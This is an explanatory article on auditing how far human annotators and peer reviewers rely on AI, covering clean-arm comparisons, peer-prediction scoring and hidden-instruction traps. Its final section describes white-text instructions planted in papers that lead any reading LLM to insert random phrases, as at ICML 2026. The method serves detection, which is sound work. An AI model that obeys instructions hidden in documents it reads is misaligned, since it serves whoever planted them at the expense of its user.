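Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, had four policy experts assign topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript unaided and another with GPT-4's suggestions, and each transcript was labelled once each way. The experts' average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them.

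Every expert saw suggestions throughout the assisted transcript, so the AI-use share there was 100%. But an auditor who used GPT-4's own labels as the AI arm, with agreement of 100%, would have calculated a share of (71.5 − 43.9) / (100 − 43.9) = 49%, because the experts ended up about halfway between their unaided judgment and the AI's. The formula applies only approximately to kappas.

In general, if annotators who use AI move a fraction w of the way from clean agreement to the AI arm's agreement, the estimate is s × w. In the example, an estimate of 20% could mean that annotators copied 20% of their labels from AI, consulted it for 40% of labels and moved halfway towards it, or consulted it for every label and moved a fifth of the way. The minimum share of changed labels is 7% in all three cases.

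To separate s from w, the auditor needs an AI arm that resembles real use, where annotators have a chatbot open but can ignore it. If agreement in that arm is 77.5%, the AI-use share is 7 / 17.5 = 40%. This assumes that annotators in production rely on AI as much as those in the AI arm, but reliance varies widely between people. In the study by Choi and colleagues, one expert's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 29.0% to 84.4%, while another's rose only from 59.6% to 62.2%. Some of that difference may come from the transcripts, since each expert had only one per condition. The researchers report a very small p-value for the overall effect, but their test treats 176 paragraphs as independent evidence even though they came from four people. I would put more weight on the rise in agreement for all four experts and on all four transcripts.

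When annotators follow an AI's advice, their labels also become a poor test of that AI. In their preregistered 2025 experiment with 410 annotators, Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's tags against the majority votes of each group. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the AI's tags that were right with the share of the right tags it found. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against annotators who had no help and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen its own suggestions. On the theme of health education and support, GPT-4 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. The models' tags were the same in both comparisons, so the higher scores came from changes in the human labels.

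Agreement among the annotators would not have revealed the AI's influence, because developers often read unanimity as a sign of reliable labels. Just 8% of the tags GPT-4 proposed were applied by all five unaided workers, compared with 28% to 38% among workers who saw the suggestions. The labels made without AI are therefore worth keeping after the audit as a test set, particularly for the models that annotators are likely to have consulted.

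The same experiment shows why the choice of reference AI matters. Llama's tags had an F1 of 0.62 when scored against GPT-4's, so the two models resembled each other more than either resembled the unaided workers, but they were far from interchangeable. If annotators in the earlier example used a chatbot that matches the auditor's reference on 80% of items instead of 95%, the AI-use share is 7 / 20 = 35%, not 20%. Auditors can repeat the calculation with several popular chatbots to get some idea of how much the result depends on this choice.

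### When the clean arm leaks

The most serious threat to the estimate is AI use in the clean arm. Suppose 10% of its labels secretly come from AI. Its agreement with the reference is then 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 95 = 63.5%, and the estimate drops to (67 − 63.5) / (95 − 63.5) = 11%, even though the true share is still 20%.

| Clean-arm labels secretly made with AI | Measured clean agreement | Estimated AI-use share |
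|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 63.5% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 67.0% | 0.0% |

If the leak is ℓ, the estimate is (s − ℓ) / (1 − ℓ). It therefore reflects how much more AI is used in production than in the clean arm, and it is zero if both use AI equally, however common that use is. A 10% leak also lowers the minimum for changed labels from 7% to 3.5%. Since a leak can only lower these figures, a clearly positive result still holds, but a result near zero may just mean that the clean arm used AI about as much as production did.

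Asking people not to use AI and making it inconvenient are the cheapest ways to set up a clean arm, and neither seems to be enough. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tested both in July 2023 on Prolific, a crowd-work platform popular with researchers. The task was to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. The researchers trained a classifier on summaries from before LLMs were in common use and on summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4. Among 168 workers who had no instructions about AI, they estimated that about a third used it. They then split 720 workers at random into nine groups, with these estimates of LLM use:

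| | No barrier | Text shown as an image | Copy-paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either barrier cut use by almost half, while asking for a summary "in your own words" with no barrier had no measurable effect. The groups had about 80 people each, so the numbers are rough. The 95% interval around 15.8% runs from 11.8% to 20.4%. Even so, 16% AI use in the clean arm would reduce the estimate in the running example from 20% to about 5%.

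Other measures in the trial gave lower figures, which may be too low. A stricter test, which checked for implausibly fast work and stray text pasted from ChatGPT's interface, found no AI use in the group with a direct request and no copy-paste. That result is partly automatic, because workers who can't paste can't leave stray pasted text. Self-reports also missed AI use, since only 11 of the 31 workers caught by the strict test admitted to using an LLM.

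More recent evidence suggests that where workers are recruited can matter more than which barrier to AI use they face. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) report a short survey about drones and privacy that they ran in July and August 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using an LLM, compared with 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older platform. The figure was zero in a Prolific group asked to avoid AI, but with 50 people in each group, the difference was four people and could easily be chance.

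On MTurk they disabled copying and pasting, and still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI. It is unclear how much of the fall from 83.7% is real, because their main detection method relied on copy and paste events. Some participants may have turned off the block, since 13.7% of responses lacked the keystroke data that the survey page should have recorded.

With the barrier in place, people on MTurk also gave useless answers in 29.4% of responses, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Careless clean labels raise the estimate, the opposite of a leak's effect. If 30% of clean labels on a two-way choice were random clicks, which match the AI half the time, clean agreement would fall from 60% to 57%. The estimate would then rise from 20% to 26%, and an auditor would attribute the increase to AI when careless labels had caused it.

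AI can also influence labels made without it, through the labelling instructions. In the study by Choi and colleagues, the experts chose from a list of 20 topics for the transcripts they labelled without AI. They had agreed on that list together, after two of them had worked from GPT-4's suggestions, and eight of the 20 topics exactly matched ones GPT-4 had generated. An auditor should check whether AI helped write the guidelines before treating any set of labels as free of AI influence.

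### Other differences between the arms

A supervised room without internet access would stop most leaks, and activity logs can help confirm that the conditions held. But the stricter the conditions, the less the clean arm resembles ordinary work. For example, supervised annotators may read more carefully, and if the AI is usually right, they will then agree with it more often. If supervision alone raised clean agreement from 60% to 63%, the estimate would fall from 20% to 12.5%. If careful reading mostly exposes the AI's mistakes, clean agreement would fall and the estimate would be too high. Each point of change in clean agreement moves the estimate by more than two points.

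Asking people not to use AI can itself change how they work. In the 2023 trials, workers who were directly asked not to use it kept fewer of the important keywords from the abstract. The journal version, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, reports a drop of 5.8% and suggests that these workers hesitated to copy phrases from the original, perhaps because they feared their work would look AI-generated.

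An AI arm in a laboratory has the same weakness. Before their online survey, Xu and Malkin ran a pilot with 88 student volunteers, randomly assigning each to use an LLM or not. They had hoped to train detectors on the results but found that the students behaved unlike online workers. None browsed other websites during the survey, which online participants often do, and some who used an LLM submitted its long answers without shortening them. An AI arm like this would probably make production annotators seem to follow the AI more closely than they do, so the estimated share of AI use would be too low.

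Pay is easier to match between arms, and modest differences in pay may not matter much. Beck and colleagues offered half of their annotators a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but the bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to how often people corrected the AI. The bonus was small and most people could not win it, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of paying annotators in the clean arm double the usual rate.

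Who agrees to take part is a bigger worry. In the same experiment, attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than demographics did, and sceptics caught more of the AI's errors. Beck and colleagues planned to use people who had already answered a survey about those attitudes, but only 39% of them came back for the annotation task, so the researchers recruited the other participants directly from Prolific. The direct recruits corrected the AI about as often as the survey respondents who liked AI most did. A clean arm made up of volunteers could easily contain too many sceptics or too many people who never needed AI.

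To limit this, the auditor can pick annotators at random from the production workforce, instead of advertising for volunteers, and record who refuses. The auditor can then usually compare the earlier production labels of those who refused with those of the people who accepted. If the labels from those who refused matched the AI more often, the clean arm is probably not representative.

Differences in label frequencies may reflect carelessness among heavy AI users as well as the AI's opinions. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected LLM users answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from everyone else. Only 67.4% of them passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others, although all three chatbots the researchers tried answered it correctly. Many of these people may have used an LLM for the written answers and clicked through the rest at random.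 The total variation distance includes changes from both copying and random clicking. Agreement with the AI can help to distinguish them, since copying raises agreement, while random clicking lowers it wherever people match the AI more often than chance.

### Labels from before ChatGPT

Ideally the auditor would have labels that people made without AI in ordinary, unsupervised conditions. Labels from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 come closest, but other things besides AI have changed since then.

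Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, compared written answers from four surveys conducted in 2021 with answers from three conducted in 2023 and 2024. They asked several LLMs whether an AI had written each answer. These are the shares that two of the LLMs flagged:

| Survey topic | Date | Recruited from | Flagged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Flagged by GPT-4 |
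|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected devices | March 2021 | MTurk | 13.9% | 56.0% |
| Software (app users) | June 2021 | Reddit, Craigslist | 1.2% | 35.9% |
| Software (non-users) | June 2021 | Reddit, Craigslist | 7.0% | 37.7% |
| Crowdsourcing | September 2021 | MTurk | 2.5% | 39.4% |
| Energy | July 2023 | MTurk | 48.7% | 32.1% |
| Software | March 2024 | Prolific | 18.2% | 62.1% |
| Cybercrime | June 2024 | MTurk | 24.8% | 66.8% |

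GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged an average of 6.2% of the 2021 answers and 30.6% of the later ones as involving AI. If every flag in 2021 was a false alarm and the false alarm rate stayed the same, at least (30.6 − 6.2) / (100 − 6.2) = 26% of the later answers involved AI. GPT-4 flagged an average of 42.3% of the 2021 answers and 53.7% of the later ones, so the same calculation gives a minimum of 20%.

Those two figures are reasonably close, but the detectors disagree on individual surveys. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged more answers in the 2023 energy survey than in any other, while GPT-4 flagged fewer there than its average for 2021. Subtracting GPT-4's 2021 false alarm rate would therefore give the energy survey a negative share of AI use. One possible reason is that its answers were less than half as long as those from 2021, and a false alarm rate measured on longer answers may not apply to them. Nobody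 knows the true share for the later surveys, so we can't tell which detector came closer.

The surveys also differed in topic and in where the researchers found participants. Even before ChatGPT, the share flagged by GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 1.2% to 13.9%, so changing the survey could by itself move the result by more than ten points. Restricting the comparison to MTurk removes the difference in recruitment, and the average still rises from 8.2% to 36.7%. But the people on MTurk may have changed too. Xu and Malkin found that 40.8% of their MTurk participants in 2025 had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together. A before-and-after comparison can therefore pick up a decline in the quality of the workforce along with the spread of AI.

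Preference labels are also harder to compare over time because the items have changed. Annotators in 2021 compared answers from much weaker models, and no old labels exist for the answers annotators judge today. An auditor can avoid this problem by mixing old items, unannounced, into the current production queue. If the original labels match an AI's choices on 60% of these items and today's labels match on 67%, the seven-point rise can't be due to a change in the items.

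The increase in agreement between annotators and the AI could still have causes other than AI use, such as new guidelines or turnover among the annotators. People who read chatbot answers every day may also have developed preferences that match the AI's labels. AI would then have influenced their judgment, but this doesn't count towards the AI-use share as long as the annotators made the choices themselves. If the old dataset is public, the AI may have learned to reproduce the original labels in training, which would raise its agreement with the old annotators and hide some of the increase.

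If the budget allows, an auditor should also have a present-day clean arm, whose labelers work without AI, label the old items. If the new labels match the AI about as often as the original ones did, then supervision, turnover and changing tastes probably haven't shifted agreement much, unless their effects cancel out. If the new labels match the AI noticeably more often, the cause could be AI leaking into the clean arm or a real change in what unaided people prefer. The auditor can then report an estimate for each explanation, using the original labels as the baseline for a leak and the new ones as the baseline for a change in preferences.

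## Can AI influence be found in the labels alone?

An audit may start after the work is over, with only a table of who gave which label to which item. If the labels are multiple-choice, there is no text to analyse, and there may also be no activity logs or clean arm. The auditor can still run an AI on the same items and compare its labels with the annotators' labels. Where several people labelled the same item, the auditor can also compare them with one another. A high match rate between the annotators and the AI is poor evidence of copying on its own.

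### Why people and AI agree without copying

Two labellers who are both usually right will usually agree. Liu (2023), in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, cites a test in which GPT-4 judged whether reviews were positive or negative with 93% accuracy, and well-trained annotators managed 95.3%. If their mistakes were unrelated, an annotator and GPT-4 would give the same label on

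0.953 × 0.93 + 0.047 × 0.07 = 89%

of the reviews without any copying. If they tended to make mistakes on the same reviews, the figure would be higher.

People and AI seem to find the same items hard. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) and 13 LLMs each classified the same 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same instructions. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the seven studies where the three researchers agreed most, alpha averaged 0.61 among them and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between them and the LLMs, leaving out one older model. In the other seven, it was 0.28 among the researchers and between 0.29 and 0.44 with the LLMs, so on these harder tasks the LLMs agreed with the researchers at least as well as the researchers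 agreed with each other.

The LLMs also disagreed with people mainly on texts that people disagreed about. In the more reliable studies, the LLMs' agreement with one researcher averaged about 0.89 on texts where the other two researchers agreed with each other, and 0.66 where they didn't. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, helped to write the instructions. This may have favored LLMs slightly, but the main findings held in three studies with their original, more detailed instructions.

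Other researchers have tested whether swapping an AI into a group of annotators changes how well the group agrees. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one person at a time with an LLM. They found the LLM statistically equivalent to a human annotator on film ratings. They could not show equivalence on political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, but this does not establish that the LLM differed from people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) reports a similar test of 45 combinations of LLMs and prompts on labelled images. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Measuring group agreement is therefore much better at detecting inaccurate AI annotators than accurate ones.

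Developers tune LLMs on human preference labels much like the ones under audit, so when an LLM often agrees with the audited labels, the agreement may reflect its training rather than AI influence on the annotators.

Without a control group to show how often unaided annotators match the AI, a match rate of 67% could mean that a fifth of the labels came from AI or that none did.

### Scoring annotators against one another

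An alternative is to look at how the annotators' labels relate to each other. Peer prediction methods score people by how well their answers predict other people's answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the approach in 2005 to reward truthful reports when nobody can check them against a correct answer.

Counting agreements alone doesn't work, because people who don't read the items can score higher than people who do. Suppose 5% of comments are toxic and careful annotators judge 90% of comments correctly, whether toxic or not. Two careful annotators then agree on 82% of comments, while someone who marks every comment "not toxic" without reading it agrees with a careful annotator on 86%.

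*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) solves this with a score called correlated agreement. The score is how often two people's labels agree on the same item, minus how often one person's label on an item agrees with the other's label on a different item. The two careful annotators' labels would agree 75.9% of the time on different comments, so they score 82 − 75.9 = 6.1 points. The person who never reads agrees with a careful annotator 86% of the time whether the comments are the same or different, and so scores zero.

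This correction doesn't catch copying from AI. When annotators paste items into the same chatbot, their labels match far more often on the same item than across different items, so they score well, sometimes better than people who labeled the items themselves.

### Removing the agreement that an AI can explain

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted correlated agreement to deal with copying. (The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has "LLM-contaminated" in its title instead of "LLM-corrupted".) Their method takes only items to which an AI gives the same label and checks whether two annotators still agree about which of those items differ from the rest. People who read the comments tend to pick out the same exceptions, while someone who copied the AI will have given every item in the group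 the same label.

The auditor calculates each annotator's score as follows:

1. Run an AI on the items and sort them into groups by its label, such as "toxic" and "not toxic".
2. Within each group, work out which pairs of labels count as agreement. A pair counts if two annotators give it to the same item more often than they would by chance. With two options, this usually just means identical labels.
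3. For each item the annotator labelled, pick at random a peer who labelled it too. If their labels agree, add a bonus of 1.
4. Pick at random another item from the same group that the peer labelled. If the annotator's label on the original item agrees with the peer's label on this other item, subtract a penalty of 1.
5. Average the results within each group, then combine the groups in proportion to their size.

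Here is an invented example with 1,000 comments and two unaided annotators, whose disagreements go equally in both directions:

| | AI says toxic (400 comments) | AI says not toxic (600 comments) |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators say toxic | 60% | 10% |
| Both say not toxic | 20% | 70% |
| They disagree | 20% | 20% |
| Average bonus (agreement on the same comment) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average penalty (agreement on different comments) | 0.58 | 0.68 |
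| Score | 0.22 | 0.12 |

In the left-hand group, each annotator says "toxic" 70% of the time, so their labels on two different comments agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The overall score is 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.16.

An annotator who copied the AI would label every comment in the left-hand group "toxic". An unaided peer labels 70% of those comments "toxic", so the copier's bonus and penalty both average 0.70 and cancel. They also cancel in the other group and when both annotators copy the AI, so a copier's score is zero.

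Without the grouping, two unaided annotators in this example would score 0.28 under ordinary correlated agreement, a mixed pair 0.24 and two copiers 0.48. A copier would therefore outscore an unaided annotator if more than one in seven of their peers were copiers.

The score estimates a quantity called conditional mutual information, which measures how strongly two annotators' labels are related once the AI's label is known. Write X₁ and X₂ for the two annotators' labels and Z for the AI's. Zhang and colleagues use the version

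I(X₁; X₂ | Z) = sum over z of P(z) × sum over a and b of |P(a, b | z) − P(a | z) × P(b | z)|

Here P(z) is the share of items the AI labels z, and P(a, b | z) is how often the annotators label the same item a and b within that group. The product P(a | z) × P(b | z) is how often they would do so if their labels were unrelated. The formula adds up the gaps between the two, ignoring their signs, and averages the groups by size. In the example, all four gaps are 0.11 in the left-hand group and 0.06 in the right-hand group, so

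I = 0.4 × 0.44 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.32

This is twice the score of 0.16, because the bonus and penalty count only the pairs with positive gaps. The paper treats the score and the formula as equal, but a constant factor of two doesn't change how annotators rank.

### When the method can fail

A copier scores zero in the example because the auditor's AI gave the same labels the copier submitted. In practice, a chatbot can answer differently when asked again. Suppose that, in the group of comments the auditor's AI labelled "toxic", the chatbot would repeat that label every time on 80% of comments but only half the time on the rest. Two copiers would then tend to differ from the auditor's AI on the same uncertain comments, and would score 0.08 in that group instead of zero.

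Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. Under the stronger one, annotators who combine their own judgment with an AI's answer, in any way, can score at most slightly higher than they would by reporting honestly. It requires the auditor's AI labels to account for nearly all the correlation between the copied labels, and between those labels and the truth. The weaker guarantee covers only annotators who, on each item, either report their own judgment or ignore it by copying or guessing. It requires only that, within the groups, two people's labels be more closely related than two copied labels, or than a copied label and a person's.

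To test these conditions, the researchers ran five LLMs three times each on every item, using one run as the auditor's labels and the other two as copied labels. The stronger condition failed because the copied labels remained correlated after grouping, even when all three runs came from one model. The weaker condition generally held if the auditor used the same model as the copier. Pairs of human labels were more closely related than pairs of copied labels in 99 of 100 combinations of models and label types.

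The exception was GPT-4 on preference labels, where two copied sets scored 0.256 on the formula and two human sets scored 0.225. This matters because reward models learn from preference labels and GPT-4 was one of the two most capable models tested. Before grouping, GPT-4's preference labels were also more closely related to a person's than two experts' labels were to each other, which is another case of innocent agreement.

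If the auditor uses a different model from the one annotators copied, the copied labels often stay clearly correlated with human ones. An auditor who doesn't know which chatbots annotators used can calculate the score with several candidates and keep each annotator's lowest result, since a copier should score poorly with at least one of them. In simulations where copiers chose between two models and the auditor had both, this gave the most consistent results of the methods tested. It is less likely to catch copying from a model the auditor hasn't tried.

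Zhang and colleagues argue that copiers who each use a different model are less of a concern because their labels will look like outliers. Current models may agree with each other too often for this to hold. Nakamura and colleagues found that their 13 LLMs were close to unanimous on texts that the human coders agreed about.

Annotators who consult an AI and then decide for themselves are even harder to find. Of the 400 comments that the AI labels "toxic", an annotator might be unsure about 10% and accept the AI's verdict only on those. If the annotator would otherwise have marked them "not toxic" and the peer marks them "toxic", agreement with the peer rises from 80% to 90%, while the penalty rises only from 0.58 to 0.62. The annotator's score in this group rises from 0.22 to 0.28, even though AI changed one label in ten.

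The stronger guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a model in which annotators have a judgment but no degree of confidence in it. Zhang and colleagues also construct a case in which two annotators score higher if each answers "yes" whenever either they or the AI would say yes than if both report their own judgment. They regard such strategies as complex and impractical. I am less sure, since asking a chatbot about difficult items is ordinary, and the experts in the study by Choi and colleagues ended up about halfway between their own judgment and GPT-4's.

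### Tests with simulated copiers

Real datasets don't record which annotators copied, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some annotators in two existing datasets with simulated cheats. One dataset had 3,459 social media comments, which workers on MTurk had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The other had 10,461 comparisons of two LLM answers, each rated on a five-point scale by two ordinary annotators and two experts from Prolific.

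The simulation included three kinds of cheats. Some submitted an LLM's label on every item, some drew labels at random in the dataset's overall proportions, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the annotators.

The researchers measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen original annotator gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cheat, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking. These are the average AUCs on the preference data, according to which model the LLM copiers used:

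| Model copied | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Agreement against the AI | Dawid–Skene | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

"Agreement against the AI" counts only the items where two annotators agree with each other and differ from the auditor's AI. Dawid–Skene, a standard method from 1979, alternates between estimating the right answers and each annotator's error rates until the estimates stop changing.

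The new method has a large advantage only when workers copy GPT-4. It is also more consistent in that case. In the worst tenth of simulated crowds, its AUC was 0.77 or lower, while the alternatives scored 0.45 or lower, which is worse than chance. When workers copied other models, Dawid–Skene did as well or better, probably because those models' preferences were further from people's, so copied answers looked like poor work. On the hateful, offensive and toxic labels, the new method scored between 0.85 and 0.94 against GPT-4 copiers, but ordinary correlated agreement was only one or two points behind.

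The method did well with GPT-4 on preference data, even though this was the only combination that failed the weaker condition. This is probably because LLM copiers were never more than a fifth of the crowd, so most of their peers were not copying GPT-4. If most annotators had copied it, the copiers might have outscored everyone else.

These AUCs measure how well the method finds random clickers and people who kept giving the same label, as well as AI use, so they don't show how well it finds AI use alone. The tests also treat every original annotator as honest, although the researchers acknowledge that some may have been cheating. If some Prolific annotators had already used AI, a low score for them would count as an error, and the true AUC could be higher than the reported one.

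All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones could make the problem harder. The method depends on people agreeing with one another about where the AI is wrong. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent LLMs mostly differ from a person's label on texts where people also disagree among themselves, so there is less of this agreement to measure. Zhang and colleagues add that if LLMs became much more accurate than people, the remaining agreement between people might consist of shared mistakes, which would raise the score. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a later paper on peer prediction, uses it to evaluate and train LLMs but doesn't test whether it can find annotators who copied from an LLM.

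Zhang and colleagues also tried a version for written feedback. They had GPT-4 turn reviews of 500 ICLR papers into 19 scores for qualities such as novelty and clarity, then removed whatever each review had in common with an AI review of the same paper. Comparing what remained caught simulated cheats better than comparing the reviews directly. In principle, this version would not flag a reviewer who used AI only to polish the wording, because the judgments would still be the reviewer's own. However, the "human" reviews came from ICLR 2024, where Liang and colleagues found AI-modified text.

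### Why a ranking doesn't give the AI-use share

An AUC of 0.85 measures how well the scores rank honest annotators above cheats, but an auditor still has to choose a score below which to flag people. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that flagged 5% of honest annotators would catch only about 43% of cheats. To estimate the share of cheats from the share of people flagged, the auditor would need to know both of these rates for the production data, and they can't be determined from the labels alone.

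A low score can also have several causes. In the worked example, someone who copied 30% of their labels would score 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.11, and so would someone who clicked at random on 30% of items. An annotator whose values differ from everyone else's could score close to zero while answering every question sincerely. This is a serious drawback when annotators are meant to represent the public, because removing the lowest scorers could remove minority views. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) raises a related concern that rewarding effort through such scores may disadvantage people with little time or little familiarity with the task.

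Averaging over the whole dataset doesn't solve this. If a share s of labels came from the AI and copying was unrelated to the difficulty of the items, the average score in the example would be

average score = (1 − s)² × 0.16

because only pairs of labels in which neither annotator copied add anything. An average of 0.10 would then imply an AI-use share of about 20%. But the 0.16 is what unaided annotators would score on these items, and finding that number takes a clean arm. Without one, the auditor can't rule out that nobody used AI and that annotators clicked at random on a fifth of the items, which would also give 0.10.

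## How do hidden instructions expose AI-written feedback?

In a hidden-instruction trap, an auditor plants a sign of AI use rather than looking for signs that AI happens to leave. The task file contains text that people don't see, such as white letters on a white page, instructing any AI that reads the file to include a certain phrase in its answer. An annotator who gives the file to a chatbot and submits the reply also submits the phrase. The auditor then searches each comment for the phrase planted in its task.

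Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, developed a version of the hidden-instruction method with statistical guarantees. The instruction told the LLM to include one of three kinds of phrase in its review: a fake citation made of a surname and a year, a set five-word opening, or a rare technical term. When the instruction was hidden in white text at the end of research papers, LLMs included the fake citation in 95% to 100% of their reviews, depending on the model, and the technical term in 45% to 95%. When a second LLM paraphrased the review, the fake citation remained at least 94% of the time. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, dated from early 2025 or before.

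### Why the phrase has to be random

Planting a phrase that people rarely use is not enough, because anyone who does use it would set off the test repeatedly, and even rare coincidences add up across tens of thousands of comments.

Rao and colleagues avoid all this by drawing the phrase at random from a long list. Suppose the list has 100,000 phrases and someone working unaided writes a comment that happens to contain three of them. The writer knows nothing about the draw, so the chance that the auditor planted one of those three is 3 in 100,000, whatever the writer's style. In general,

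chance of a false flag = listed phrases in the comment / phrases on the list

The auditor therefore doesn't need a sample of human writing to calibrate the test. Ye's calculation for watermarks uses a similar idea, except that the AI provider holds the secret instead of the auditor.

### The chance of even one false accusation

The chance that at least one of several things happens can't be more than the sum of their separate chances. For a whole dataset of human comments, this gives

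chance of any false flag ≤ listed phrases in all the comments / phrases on the list

Rao and colleagues searched 10,022 ICLR 2021 reviews, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed, for any of the 109,989 possible fake citations on their list. They found about 320 matches, an average of 0.032 per review, so the chance of even one false flag across all the reviews was at most 320 / 109,989, or 0.3%.

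If this figure is above the auditor's limit, the procedure drops some reviews and phrases from the test until the figure is within the limit. It starts with the reviews that contain the most phrases from the list and the phrases that appear in the most reviews. It chooses what to drop without looking at which phrase the auditor planted in which paper, so the choice can't favour or harm anyone. However, the test can no longer catch AI use in the dropped reviews.

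The more common Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk equally among the reviews, would flag nothing here. A 1% limit shared among 10,022 reviews allows each a risk of about one in a million, but any review that contains a listed citation has a risk of at least one in 109,989.

To see how much AI use the procedure would still catch, the researchers added 100 AI reviews that contained the planted phrase:

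| Planted phrase | Phrases on the list | Average number in a human review | Expected false flags if nothing is dropped | AI reviews caught with the chance of any false flag held to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | 109,989 | 0.032 | 0.003 | 100% |
| Five-word opening | 1,200 | 0.012 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Technical term | 1,000 | 4.564 | 46 | 0% |

The technical terms were rare as keywords, but nearly every review contained at least one of them. A good list therefore has many phrases that seldom appear in ordinary writing. With the 1% limit in place, none of the three kinds of phrase produced a false flag in these reviews or in 28,028 reviews from 2024.

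The guarantee covers only coincidental matches. It doesn't apply when a person finds the hidden text and repeats the phrase, because what they write then depends on which phrase was drawn. Somebody therefore has to read every flagged comment.

### The ICML 2026 case

The largest field test found so far took place at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submissions. Its reviewers are researchers rather than paid annotators, but peer reviews are also written expert feedback. The organisers describe the test in a blog post, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

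Some reviewers worked under a ban on LLMs, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Everyone under the ban had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction to include both in the review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time.

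The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who were subject to the ban. A person checked each review in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text. The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers connected to 398 of the reviewers, who had been reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work. They also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had been caught.

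Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 0.0001. They don't show the calculation, but the figure is plausible. If each of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained eight of the dictionary's phrases by chance, which make 28 possible pairs, the bound above would come to almost exactly 0.0001. If people had written all of these reviews, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 530 of them.

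Hidden instructions give strong evidence that a particular person used AI, but only a weak estimate of AI use across the dataset, because nobody knows how many cases they miss. Ordinary detectors are better suited to estimating use across a dataset than to judging individuals.

### From 795 reviews to a range

Agarwal and colleagues describe the 795 reviews as about 1% of all reviews. The 795 were all written under the ban, but the total also includes reviews by people who were allowed to use LLMs. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a group that includes several of the organisers, reports about 53,000 reviews under the ban, which makes the rate among those reviews 1.5%.

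The rate per reviewer is higher. Kim and colleagues report that 63% of the 17,886 reviewers, or about 11,300 people, were under the ban, so the trap caught roughly 4.5% of those reviewers.

With almost no false alarms, the general correction formula reduces to dividing the number of catches by the catch rate:

| Assumed catch rate | Reviews made with AI | Share of reviews under the ban |
|---|---|---|
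| 100% | 795 | 1.5% |
| 80% | about 990 | 1.9% |
| 40% | about 1,990 | 3.8% |
| 10% | 7,950 | 15% |
| 3% | 26,500 | 50% |

The first row is a firm minimum. The 80% row looks like the natural estimate, but the advance tests measured only one of the three things that have to happen:

catch rate = (share of AI use in which the AI reads the file) × (share of those cases in which it follows the instruction) × (share of those in which the phrases reach the submitted text)

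If the first were 50% and the last 75%, and the model followed the hidden instruction 80% of the time, the catch rate would be only 30%. An auditor can measure in advance how often popular chatbots follow the instruction by running them on the files that contain it, but the other two terms depend on what people do in private. The organisers acknowledge that the method may catch only the most careless copying, and that it was public for almost the whole review period.

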